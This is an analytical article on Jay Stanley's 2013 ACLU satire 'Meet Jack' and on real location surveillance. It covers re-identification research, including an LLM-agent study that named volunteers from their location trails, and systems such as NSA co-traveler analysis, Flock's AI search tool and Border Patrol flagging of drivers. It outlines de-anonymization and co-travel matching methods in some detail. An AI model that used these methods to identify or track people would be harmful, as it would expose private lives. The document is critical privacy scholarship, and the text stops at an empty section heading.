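# Jay Stanley's "Meet Jack" and what location records reveal to governments

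## The 2013 memo and what it shows

"Meet Jack. Or, What The Government Could Do With All That Location Data" is a short fictional memo about government surveillance. Jay Stanley, a privacy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), published it on the ACLU's website on December 5, 2013. In the memo, an official who runs a new tracking system writes to a police commissioner to show off what it can do, using a man named Jack R. Benjamin as the example. From records of where Jack has been, the official infers details of his love life, friendships and union work, then describes an alert that Jack may be about to drive drunk.

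Stanley began working on privacy and technology at the ACLU in August 2001, according to a speaker biography from Commercial UAV Expo, a drone industry event. He is now a senior policy analyst at the ACLU and edits Free Future, its blog on emerging technology, according to his ACLU biography.

The post imitates the leaked documents that were in the news when it appeared. One day earlier, *The Washington Post* had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting cellphone locations in bulk, a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *NSA's haul* (2013). The report drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Newspapers had been publishing such documents for six months, and readers were used to seeing officials describe secret programs in the tone of an office presentation, so a chatty internal memo with screenshots looked like the next leak. In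 his original introduction, which ACLU of Texas preserves, Stanley presented it as a "future memo" that might soon "be uncovered".

The ACLU had tried something similar in its 2004 video "Ordering Pizza in 2015", a satire about a customer whose personal data a company had pieced together. In February 2013, Stanley wrote on the ACLU's blog that nobody there had expected a real company to be so blunt with a customer, and that the bluntness was the parody. He also repeated a journalist's remark that the video had failed to anticipate location tracking. "Meet Jack" covered location tracking later that year, and its format, a confidential memo, gave the narrator a better reason to be frank. The ACLU's communications staff then turned the post into a video, which Stanley announced on the blog on February 20, 2014.

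### Where the records come from

The official's system uses data from cell phones, license plate readers and unnamed "other sources". Location data here means time-stamped records of where a phone, a vehicle or a person was. Cell phones and license plate readers produce these records quite differently.

A phone that is switched on keeps looking for the best signal, which usually comes from the nearest cell site, a set of antennas on a tower or building. Most smartphones connect several times a minute, even when nobody is using them, and each connection creates a time-stamped record. The Supreme Court described this process in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which Open Casebook reprints. Cell-site records place a phone somewhere in the area that an antenna covers, so they are more precise in a city than in open country. Phone apps can locate a phone much more precisely. *Chatrie v. United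 States* (2026) describes a Google service that combined satellite positioning with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell signals to log a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. The cell-site records in *Carpenter* placed a phone only within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

A license plate reader photographs each passing car, turns the plate into text, and checks it against a "hot list" of plates police are looking for. The ACLU's *You Are Being Tracked* (2013), which Stanley contributed to, drew on 26,000 pages of documents from police departments and state agencies. Its main finding was that these systems typically keep the photograph, plate, date, time and place for every car, wanted or not. In Minneapolis, fewer than one percent of the 805,000 scans made in June 2012 matched a hot list. Police could pool the remaining records with those of other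 departments, and software could then plot every sighting of one vehicle or every vehicle seen at one location.

Those two functions correspond to the first two of three operations in Stanley's memo. First, the official reads one person's history, which requires only that person's records. Second, the official compares that history with other people's, which requires everybody's records. Third, the system predicts conduct, which requires everybody's records and some theory of what people who move in a certain way are about to do. The memo doesn't mark the shifts between these operations, so a reader can easily miss how much more each one requires.

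### Jack's own trail

The full text on the ACLU's *Meet Jack* page opens with a screenshot of the drunk-driving alert. The official sets the alert aside to look around first, and views a map of Jack's movements over one day, then an overlay of his car trips, then a heat map for 2011 and 2012, shaded to show where he spent the most time. These maps show only Jack's positions, and nobody has inferred anything from them yet.

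Another click ranks the places where Jack spends his time. This step requires more than location data, because the ranking means little until the system turns coordinates into labels such as "a private home" or "a union hall." The official doesn't say where the labels come from, but property records and a business directory would be enough.

One of the top entries is a house at 246 Maple Road, where the visit log shows Jack regularly staying overnight. The official concludes that the occupant "must be a lover". Jack seems to have left at 3:50 a.m. on February 2, 2013, and he did not come back for almost six weeks, which the official reads as "a temporary breakup". The next screen gives the owner's name, Mary Smith.

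The records show only that Jack's phone or car was at a certain address on certain nights. The romance and the breakup are guesses. Jack might be looking after a sick relative or renting a room near a job, and the six weeks away could be a work trip. The guesses are probably good, which is part of why the passage is uncomfortable to read, but nobody checks them. A few screens later, the official refers to "his lover" without any hedge, treating the guess as part of the file.

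### Everyone else's

The official asks, "just out of curiosity", who else has been visiting Mary Smith, and the system lists the visitors to her address. One of them, Bill Montgomery, has spent a few nights there, and the official wonders whether Jack knows.

Nobody suspects Smith or Montgomery of anything. They appear because the official searched for people who had been at a particular place, whereas the earlier screens showed where a particular person had been. This kind of search works only if the system already holds records on everyone, since nobody could have known two years in advance that Maple Road would be of interest. It also requires a way to link a plate or a phone to a name, through vehicle registrations or phone company accounts.

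The official next sees that Jack often goes to the union hall, calls him "quite a union activist", and suggests talking to George "over at BigCorp" in case Jack has had a part in the trouble there. George also serves at the fusion center, one of the offices where US police and other agencies pool intelligence. This is the first time the official proposes acting on the records, and it would mean tipping off a company about a man's union work when no crime is involved.

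The official then lists all the vehicles that have parked at the hall, the times of Jack's visits, and the cars that were there with his on a chosen day. A diagram links the cars that tend to turn up together. From this diagram, the official concludes that Jack and three others are "really the heart of the operation". They may be, but their attendance records would look the same if the four of them ran the union's softball team or shared lifts.

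The official then asks where Jack tends to be between 2 and 5 a.m. and who is close to him at those hours. Smith heads the list, followed by several men, each with an average distance in yards. From the distances, the official infers that the men "didn't share a bedroom" with Jack and are "perhaps just friends" who put him up after a party. These distances presumably come from phones, since a parked car's location reveals little about which bedroom its owner is in. One man, a Mr. Narushima, doesn't fit the explanation, because he and Jack spent a night four yards apart at neither man's home. The official guesses that he is "a camping buddy or something", notes that another click would show the place, and moves on. A final chart shows who is most often physically near Jack at any hour.

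### The drunk-driving alert

Only now does the official return to the alert, which concerns DUI, driving under the influence. A button marked "Factor diagnosis" brings up four reasons for it:

- A social gathering was in progress, which the system would see as phones or cars collecting at one address.
- Several guests' trails included stops at liquor stores. For this the system must join the trails to a directory of businesses.
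- One guest "has a prior", an earlier offense, which comes from criminal records.
- Another guest had already left, and software that monitors movements live had judged his pattern "highly suggestive of DUI".

None of the four items shows Jack drinking. The official connects them to Jack only through his presence at the party. The system turns some information about a gathering into a risk score for one of the people there.

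The last factor, which looks like the strongest, rests on an unconfirmed suspicion. No officer reached the departing guest in time to test him, so nobody knows whether he was drunk, but the official has put his plate on a watchlist anyway. The suspicion now counts against Jack, and it will also count against the guest the next time he drives. The software predicts the best place to intercept Jack and directs officers there.

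The official closes with two more alerts from the same day. In one, three people on government watchlists had gathered in the same place, which investigators attributed to coincidence. In the other, the software flagged movements that suggested criminal behavior, but the suspect turned out to be a real estate agent. Agents make short stops at other people's houses throughout the working day, which could explain the alert.

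The commissioner sees three alerts from one day. Investigators have looked into two, and both were false alarms. The third is Jack's, and Stanley never says how it turned out. We can't calculate an error rate from three invented alerts, but the official's lack of embarrassment about them is one of the sharper jokes in the piece.

The ACLU report of that July contains earlier versions of much of this material in a set of invented scenarios. A student who tends bar at night keeps getting pulled over on suspicion of drunk driving because the police know she is driving home from a bar. The FBI looks into a kindergarten teacher whose car has twice been parked near a man on a terrorist watch list. A mayor uses old plate records to expose a rival's affair. The student and the teacher are plainly innocent, but Jack might really be about to drive drunk. His case is harder because some readers will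 want the police to stop him.

Stanley's idea of prediction also had a precedent. The same report cites a 2010 directive in which New Jersey's attorney general contemplated using pattern analysis of license plate data to detect suspicious activity.

### Reception, and what a fiction can establish

The post circulated within days. Boing Boing's *Life from the near future of location surveillance* (2013) praised the format, which it took for a slide deck in the style of the Snowden leaks, and called the data mining both plausible and likely. It also wrongly said that the government had "convicted" Jack of "DUI pre-crime". In the memo, the system only flags Jack, and nobody stops, tests or charges him. The official learns everything about Smith, Montgomery and the union before any legal process begins, and that information would stay in the file even if Jack took a taxi home.

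Readers on the discussion site MetaFilter disagreed about the memo in *It's coming just that much closer to reality* (2013). One welcomed a "vivid connect-the-dots" account after months of abstract argument about surveillance. Another, posting as Ironmouth, called it both a straw man and a slippery slope, a hypothetical with no evidence behind it. Someone else found the casual tone implausible for an official document and was told that NSA staff had already abused their access to spy on love interests.

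Ironmouth has a point. A made-up memo cannot show that any agency does these things, or how often guesses like "must be a lover" are right. But even though Jack is invented, the memo can show which questions become answerable once somebody has joined the records, such as who was at the union hall on a particular evening last spring. A detective in 1980 could have answered that only if someone had stood outside with a notebook that evening. With everyone's time-stamped positions in a database, a detective could find the answer by sorting the records.

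The most interesting objection in the thread came from a reader called mmoncur, who imagined Jack as one of 2,320 people on that night's list of DUI risks, in a city with two officers. Another reader answered that the police would go after Jack *because* he was a union organizer. The memo doesn't quite support this, since his union visits are not among the four factors. But the objection seems to strengthen the worry it was meant to answer, because two officers with 2,320 names have to choose whom to pursue, and the system that gives them the names also shows them who goes to the union hall.

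One of the large assumptions in Stanley's demonstration is that the records identify the right person, which the official in "Meet Jack" never questions. A plate identifies a car and a phone account identifies a subscriber, but neither establishes who was driving or carrying the phone. The ACLU itself recognized this problem in 2013, recommending that when an alert concerns a car's registered owner, police first form a reasonable belief that the person inside is the one they want.

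The memo also assumes that someone has already linked the property records, vehicle registrations, criminal histories and watchlists, and that nothing stops an official from browsing them out of curiosity. It never mentions a warrant. Such loose rules were plausible, at least for plate readers. The ACLU quoted the policy of the police department in Pittsburg, California, which allowed their use in any routine patrol without requiring "reasonable suspicion or probable cause".

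The memo's least realistic assumption in 2013 was how fully location records covered a person's movements. The plate records that the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* obtained for Mayor R.T. Rybak's car showed 41 sightings in a year, or about one every nine days, which was too few to reconstruct a love affair. Coverage has grown since. By the end of August 2026, an advocacy organization's contributors had mapped more than 137,000 plate readers across the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 56 percent in 2013 to 91 percent in 2025, according to surveys that the U.S. Supreme Court cites in *Chatrie*. Cars still reveal less than phones because they follow their owners into fewer places, as one court pointed out in a case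 described in the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025).

Even the phone data could not have placed Jack and Mr. Narushima four yards apart, as Stanley's screenshots do, because it was accurate only to about 20 meters (22 yards). Google's service could also estimate which floor of a building a phone was on, so it might have placed them in the same building on the same night, perhaps on the same floor.

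## What studies of real location records have found

Jack is fictional, so the official's methods have to be checked against studies of real location records. Researchers have been very good at picking one person's trail out of millions. Their results on inferring relationships are less consistent. The best-known figure on prediction concerns where people will be, which is very different from whether they will break the law there.

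### Singling out one person

Companies that sell location data usually remove the names and call what remains anonymous. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested how well this protects people, using 15 months of records from 1.5 million phone users. They took a few random points from one person's trail, each an approximate place and time, and checked whether anyone else in the database had been at all of them. Four points singled out 95 percent of people, according to the MIT Media Lab's summary of its study, *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*. Researchers call the share of unique trails "unicity."

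Unicity measures how easily someone with outside knowledge of a person can find that person's trail in location records. It doesn't measure how easily they could get that knowledge or the person's name. A neighbor who had seen Jack in four places could probably find him in a file without names, but a stranger would need another way to identify him.

Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small sample, and that a national database would contain many more people with similar movements. One of them, the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of records from a million people. The share of people singled out by three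 known points fell only from 98 percent among 100,000 people to 93 percent among the full million. Using a statistical model, they estimated that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a population of 60 million.

That last figure is an estimate. The minimum they could prove is much lower, at 22 percent, though it rises to 87 percent with a fifth point. The proof assumes that people's trails are independent. Under that assumption, unicity falls ever more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line continuing the current slope must run below the true curve. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique shares an identical trail with exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate. When Farzanehfar and colleagues tried it on their own data, it predicted a two-point unicity of 30 percent for a million people, but the real value was about 70 percent.

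Hiding places and dates as well as names may not help much either. In a Japanese dataset of 100,000 people, relative coordinates and dates replaced the real ones, which hid the city and the month but kept the shape of each trail. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered the city and the dates. They flipped and rotated the map until its crowded areas lined up with the population density of Nagoya, the best match among Japan's ten largest cities. To find the dates, they looked for days off outside weekends. One was a Tuesday, and the full set of days off fitted only the autumn of 2019, when Japan had a holiday for the emperor's enthronement. Once the dates were known, the quietest day matched the day a typhoon made landfall.

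Once the researchers had the real map and dates, two points singled out about 97 percent of people. Home and workplace alone singled out 68 percent, and adding one more regularly visited place raised that to 91 percent. The researchers did not name anyone. Nagoya was still recognizable when they blurred each position by about a kilometer, and stronger protections distorted the data too much to be useful.

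### Putting a name to a trail

The official in the memo identifies the person behind a location trail by looking up who owns the house on Maple Road. Reporters have done much the same with real data. *Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy* (Thompson and Warzel, 2019), the opening article of the *New York Times* series "One Nation, Tracked," describes a leaked file from a location data company. The file contained no names, only more than 50 billion positions from over 12 million phones, recorded over several months in 2016 and 2017. In most cases, a home and an office were enough to identify a phone's owner. The reporters traced a senior Defense Department official from the 2017 Women's March to his house in Virginia, and found that his wife had also been at the march.

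The reporters showed that some phones could be identified, but their work doesn't establish how often this is possible. They concentrated on people in positions of power, who tend to be easier to look up, and did not say how many phones they failed to identify.

In 2007, John Krumm took two weeks of GPS positions from 172 drivers, worked out where each lived, and looked up those locations in an online phone directory. He named about 5 percent of the drivers. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), Thees, Müller and Templ took a similar approach with software agents built on a large language model. The agents find where a phone is at night and during working hours, turn those locations into addresses, and check a Swiss building register to see whether the home is a single household. They then search directories, employers' websites and social media for a resident who fits, and stop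 if the evidence is too weak.

The agents correctly named 18 of 43 volunteers, or 42 percent, and named one person wrongly. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. Thees and colleagues emphasize a 72 percent rate, which counts only the 25 people they could identify by hand. But Krumm's 5 percent covers all of his drivers, so 42 percent is the fairer comparison.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the language model. Online directories have changed since 2007, and nobody tested an ordinary program or a human analyst on the same task. The trails were also simulated around the volunteers' real homes and workplaces. Real trails might be noisier, but they would also include evenings out, which could give the agents more information.

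Earlier work showed that a patient analyst could often put a name to a location trail, but the time this took limited how many people anyone could identify. In this study, each attempt cost $2.24. At that price, trying to identify the owners of all 12 million phones in the *Times* file would cost about $27 million, if the directories allowed that many searches. A phone company's own records already include the subscriber's name, so this finding matters most for data that a government gets from other sources.

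### Reading someone's habits

Malte Spitz, a German Green politician, asked Deutsche Telekom for his data in 2009, sued when it withheld data, and received six months of records in a settlement, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The news site Zeit Online published an interactive map of them in 2011. According to Venohr's *The Tell-All Telephone*, the file had 35,831 rows covering 181 days, and the map shows when Spitz walked, took a train, flew, worked and slept.

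Venohr describes the individual records as mostly harmless but says that together they give a clear picture of a life. This is the mosaic effect, in which combined records reveal more than each one does alone. The journalists strengthened the effect by adding Spitz's tweets and blog posts, which often explained why he made a journey when the phone records showed only where he went. They left out whom he called, partly to protect those people. The test was an easy one, because everybody knew whose records they were and Spitz had written publicly about what he was doing. The map gives a position for every minute, but the file averages one record every seven minutes, so many of those positions must be estimates.

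Even a basic label such as "home" can be wrong. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) compared a week of movements by residents of Shenzhen, China, with their home addresses on file. For 71.4 percent of them, the neighborhood they visited most was their recorded home neighborhood. Some of the others may have spent the week elsewhere or moved without updating the file.

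The closest real counterpart to the official's inference of a "temporary breakup" is probably one that reporters made about Ben Broili, an engineer in the *Times* data. He worked at Microsoft, but one Tuesday afternoon his phone was at Amazon's main campus in Seattle. The reporters concluded that he had been at a job interview. They were right, but they could also see from his phone's location that he started work at Amazon the next month, and they could ask him. The Tuesday visit alone could have been lunch with a friend. The official has no such follow-up for Jack's six weeks away from Maple Road.

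### Guessing who matters to whom

Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer showed in 2009 that phone data can reveal friendships. They recorded which phones were near each other and who called whom, and from the two together could deduce how close a friendship was. The official in Stanley's memo has only locations, so could not combine them with call records in this way. Lazer told Northeastern University that friendship is hard to observe because "it exists in someone's head", and that friends may go years without meeting.

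David Crandall and colleagues (2010) studied social ties using only the places and times of photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr. Even pictures of landmarks with no people in them can give strong signals about someone's social ties, according to a *New Scientist* report that Gizmodo reprinted. Correcting for concerts, where thousands of strangers photograph the same stage, remained a challenge.

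Many different relationships can produce the same record. Two students who use the same library every afternoon may be in the same place at the same time more often than two brothers. *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility* counted such coincidences among users of the check-in app Foursquare in New York and Tokyo. The number of pairs who coincided a given number of times fell roughly with the cube of that number, so pairs who coincided twice were about an eighth as common as pairs who coincided once. Repeated coincidences are rare enough to be informative, but the paper says they don't show whether two people are friends, relatives or strangers.

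Distance helps somewhat in inferring relationships. Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, found that people whose phones had only a weak Bluetooth signal between them were less likely to meet again and less likely to be friends online. The official therefore has some reason to rank Jack's companions by yards. The hour and the kind of building help too, since a night in a private house rules out most strangers, though not a sister or a landlord.

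Strangers also move in similar ways. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measured how much of the predictable part of a person's movement could be recovered from other people's location records. Acquaintances' records supplied up to 94 percent of it. Records of people with no known tie to the person, who went to the same places at similar times, together supplied up to 85 percent. A shared routine is therefore rather poor evidence that two people know each other, and Jack's movements could be partly predicted from other people's phones even if he left his own at home.

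### Forecasting a place and forecasting an offense

The 93 percent figure that people quote about prediction comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010). Song et al. studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people, later dropping 5,000 whose records had too many gaps. They calculated each person's entropy, the average amount of new information in each hourly location. If a typical user moved at random among their usual phone towers, an observer would have to choose between about 64 places. Once Song et al. accounted for the order and timing of visits, the real uncertainty was 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two places.

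A result from information theory called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy:

S = H(P) + (1 − P) × log₂(N − 1)

Here S is the entropy, N is the number of places, P is the highest share of correct guesses that any method could reach, and H(P) is the uncertainty over whether a given guess is right. If S is 0.8 and N is 64, P is about 0.93.

The 93 percent figure is an upper limit, and Song et al. did not build anything that reached it. A simple rule, guessing the tower that a person used most at that hour of the week, was right about 70 percent of the time. Its accuracy was highest at night, at around 90 percent, and lowest around lunch and the evening journey home. A correct guess only placed someone within about three square kilometers, and everyone in the sample used their phone often. Cuttone et al. note that other studies have reported accuracies from under 40 percent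 to over 90. In *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (2018), they found that 20 to 25 percent of moves were to places new to the person, which a record of past visits doesn't include.

These findings don't carry over to predicting drunk driving. The simple rule works best when people are at home in bed, and a party is a departure from routine. Even a perfect forecast of Jack's route home wouldn't show how much he had drunk. Researchers can check a forecast of someone's location against the next record, but somebody has to stop the car to find out whether a driver is drunk. If police test only the drivers the system flags, they never learn how many drunk drivers it missed.

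### How an accurate alert can be mostly wrong

An invented example shows why the false-alarm rate matters so much. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 drivers are drunk, and that an alert catches 90 percent of the drunk drivers but also flags 5 percent of the sober ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 drunk drivers. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 sober drivers, so only about 15 percent of its 5,850 alerts are right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent changes the picture:

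| Invented case | Drunk drivers flagged | Sober drivers flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% drunk, 5% of sober drivers flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% drunk, 0.5% of sober drivers flagged | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 20% drunk, 5% of sober drivers flagged | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

The 15 percent rate in the top row is still fifteen times what random stops would produce, so a police department could truthfully call the system effective even though most of the people it stopped were sober.

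The bottom row applies to the memo's system only if the system can tell drunk guests from sober ones. The system looks at people leaving a party, and perhaps a fifth of them are over the limit, but its four reasons for flagging Jack would apply equally to a guest who drank only water. If the system flags everyone who drives home, its alerts are right 20 percent of the time, and an officer parked outside the house would do as well without location data.

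## Government systems that resemble the memo

Most of what the official does with Jack's records has a real counterpart. The table lists the closest one for each function and its status when journalists or the company last described it.

| What the official does | Closest real system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up where one person's car has been | Plate search from the company Flock | In use |
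| Lists who was at a certain place | Webloc, which searches phone locations from apps and advertising | In use |
| Finds people who move together | The NSA's CO-TRAVELER | In use in 2013 |
| Finds cars that turn up together | Flock's Convoy Search | Advertised in 2025 |
| Ranks a person's associates and pulls up their names and records | Flock's OS Investigate | In testing in August 2026 |
| Receives an alert about a driver's movements | The Border Patrol's plate reader program | In use in 2025 |
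| Learns that a driver may be drunk | None in the reporting on these systems | – |

### Phones that travel together

The NSA program that made the news the day before Stanley's post was far larger than anything in the memo. Gellman and Soltani (2013) reported in *NSA Tracking Cellphone Locations Worldwide, Snowden Documents Show* that the agency was gathering nearly five billion phone location records a day from at least hundreds of millions of devices. The agency analyzed them with a set of tools called CO-TRAVELER, which looked for unknown associates of people it was already watching.

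In outline, the matching starts with a list of where a target's phone was and when. The software looks for other phones that were in the same places at about the same times, then checks which of them match repeatedly. Suppose a target passes through a train station on Monday, a café on Tuesday and a hotel on Wednesday. Thousands of phones might match the station, a few dozen might match both the station and the café, and perhaps two might match all three. Those two could belong to a courier and a bodyguard, or one could be the target's own second phone.

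Like the official's search for visitors to Maple Road, the NSA's method works only with everyone's location records. The agency therefore collected them in bulk, although it had no reason to think that most phone users' movements were relevant to national security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By May 2012, an internal briefing warned that data was arriving faster than the agency could process and store it.

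Officials said that the program was lawful and aimed at foreigners. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, denied that any agency was "intentionally collecting bulk cellphone location information about cellphones in the United States." This denial covered only intentional collection. The NSA tapped cables that link mobile networks around the world and also serve American phones. It also often collected location data from the phones of Americans traveling abroad. The agency called this collection "incidental," meaning foreseeable but not deliberate. The leaked documents don't show how many Americans it affected, and officials declined to give an estimate.

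The NSA had also tried collecting phone location data inside the United States. Its director, Keith Alexander, told the Senate in October 2013 that a pilot in 2010 and 2011 had gathered samples, that analysts never had access to them, and that the agency ended the project because it had no "operational value." He didn't rule out a broader collection in the future.

### Looking up a car

Spies used CO-TRAVELER to look for foreign targets. The nearest thing an ordinary police department has to the official's system comes from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells license plate readers. Flock says its more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (2026), a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. An officer can look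 up a plate number without a warrant and see where cameras have recorded the car. The officer can also put the plate on a hot list and get an alert when it next passes a camera.

Flock lets its customers share their records, so a department can search records from well outside its own area. Thousands of agencies in 49 states can do this, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). Officers also use Flock to search for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for descriptions such as "person on skateboard," some of which mentioned the person's race.

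Stanley wrote about some of Flock's newer features in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025). In February 2025, Flock announced Multi-State Insights, a feature to alert police when "suspect vehicles" had appeared in more than one state. It also offered Convoy Search, which finds cars that often appear together, and a search for cars that had been at several chosen locations. Convoy Search does roughly what the official does when he diagrams the cars at the union hall.

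Stanley distinguished between using records to investigate someone police already suspect and using them to decide whom to suspect. He objected to police storing everyone's movements for either purpose, but he considered the second use a significant expansion. He also asked whether any movement pattern is typical of criminals but not of a far larger number of innocent people. Flock had not published its methods or error rates, so outsiders could not check.

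Stanley's evidence was Flock's marketing, which shows what the company offered but not how often police used it. The phrase "suspect vehicles" is also ambiguous. An alert that a car has crossed a state line isn't very different from a hot list if police already suspect the car, but Stanley's objection applies in full if the car becomes suspect by crossing the line. Flock also invited departments to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states," which partly supports his reading.

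The search across several locations is harder to classify. If someone has robbed three shops, a detective who looks for cars that were near all three is investigating real crimes. But the detective has no suspect yet, and the search will identify suspects by their movements alone, possibly including a person who delivers bread to all three shops.

### OS Investigate

OS Investigate, a newer Flock product that WIRED revealed in August 2026, goes further in generating suspicion. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They could see its prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the instructions given to the AI model or any checks that run on Flock's servers.

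Flock's AI tool lets officers search in ordinary language. It comes with 69 ready-made prompts that officers can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Fourteen of the prompts WIRED examined need no plate, name or physical description. For these, the officer enters a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns vehicles or people that fit. One finds cars that visited three or more shops in three days. Another looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighborhood over 14 days, and it doesn't require the officer to enter a crime.

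The software finds a driver's "associates" by ranking other drivers by how often their cars appear with that driver's car at the same Flock camera, according to *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate* (Kresak, 2026). The memo's official could see which cars had parked together at the union hall. The software's evidence is weaker, because two strangers who drive to work at the same time might pass the same camera every morning.

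The software can then connect cars to people, a step that Stanley's memo took for granted. It draws on police case files, arrest records, 911 dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. From a license plate, it can bring up names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. One prompt instead directs the software to start with people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes, and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them.

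The tool also removes buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business-owned vans from its results. This should prevent some false alarms, but the tool would probably still flag a courier who uses her own car, and presumably the real estate agent in the memo.

Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. It said OS Investigate was a separate product from its plate readers, that a small group of police agencies was helping to develop it, and that its capabilities might change before a wider release. WIRED's findings therefore show what Flock had built by August 2026, but not what most police officers could do.

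Stanley told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the tool moves from investigating suspicious people "to deciding who is suspicious." His ACLU colleague Chad Marlow worried about the editable prompts, because an AI system asked to find criminal patterns may answer differently from one asked whether there are any. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* quotes a former police officer who called the tool "completely insane," and a serving one who was "slightly uncomfortable" with the search for witnesses but thought police should use every tool available.

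### Stopping drivers for suspicious travel

The US Border Patrol was already using movement patterns to choose drivers to stop. Tau and Burke (2025) described the program in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, after interviewing eight former officials and reviewing thousands of pages of records for the Associated Press. The agency's cameras, some hidden in fake traffic barrels, record license plates near the borders and far inside the country. An algorithm flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. A person reviews the flag, and agents may then ask local police to stop the car.

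Former officials said the agency had learned what it calls "patterns of life" from the plate records and used them to pick out abnormal routes, including ones that seemed to avoid checkpoints. A short trip to the border region and back, a rental car, or a back road can look suspicious. The reporters could not determine exactly how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

In 2022 Alek Schott of Houston drove to a town near the Mexican border, spent a night in a hotel, and went to a business meeting with a female colleague the next morning. Federal agents had observed all this and asked for him to be stopped. Sheriff's deputies held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Schott sued, and his case was still pending when the Associated Press published its investigation.

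The other main example is Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving packages from South Carolina to the border for a small trucking company in February 2025. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, but the Border Patrol had requested the stop. The officer found no contraband. He arrested Gutierrez Lugo anyway, on suspicion of money laundering, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and they eventually gave up trying to seize the money and the truck. The employer estimated the legal fees at $20,000.

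Officers call these "whisper" stops, because the traffic violation hides the fact that federal agents supplied a tip. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that under Texas traffic law "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for." The practice may also hide the program's mistakes. If a flagged driver turns out to be innocent, the local records might show only a stop for speeding.

Accounts of the program's accuracy differ widely. A former agent in California said he found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens." None of these accounts is a count of stops and their results, and the 85 percent figure excludes the stops the agent made while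 he was still learning.

The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional protections. Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency asking for details, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Flock said it had paused its pilot programs with CBP "for now."

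This program is the closest real match for Jack's alert because in both, software flags a driver and police intercept him. But the program targets smugglers, and a search can confirm or refute the suspicion. Neither this investigation nor the reporting on Flock and the NSA describes a deployed system that predicts drunk driving from someone's movements.

### Buying phone locations

Federal agencies can also track phones by buying location data from private companies. One product they use is Penlink's Webloc, which gets its data from phone apps and advertising networks. It can show which devices were in a given area at a given time, but an agency would still have to link those devices to names.

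The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, stopped using Webloc in 2026, according to ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026). Two members of Congress said ATF had run more than 300 searches without a warrant, more than 200 of them for active cases. In an investigation of suspected arson at a defense contractor's facility, a prosecutor and a judge raised concerns about the data, and ATF had to get a court order for cell tower records instead. The agency called its use of Webloc a pilot and said the tool didn't meet its needs.

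Other agencies have continued to use commercial location data. Webloc's users include the US military, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and local police in Elk Grove, California, and Durham, North Carolina. FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate in 2026 that "we do purchase commercially available information," and that doing so was constitutional. For *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements*, Cox (2026) obtained an internal document showing that CBP had tracked phones with advertising data. In July a leaked document, quoted by Techdirt, listed smartphone location data among the tools available to officials across ICE.

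The scale of these purchases is unclear. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy, with some spending figures. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require law enforcement agencies to disclose their purchases too.

### Officers who looked people up

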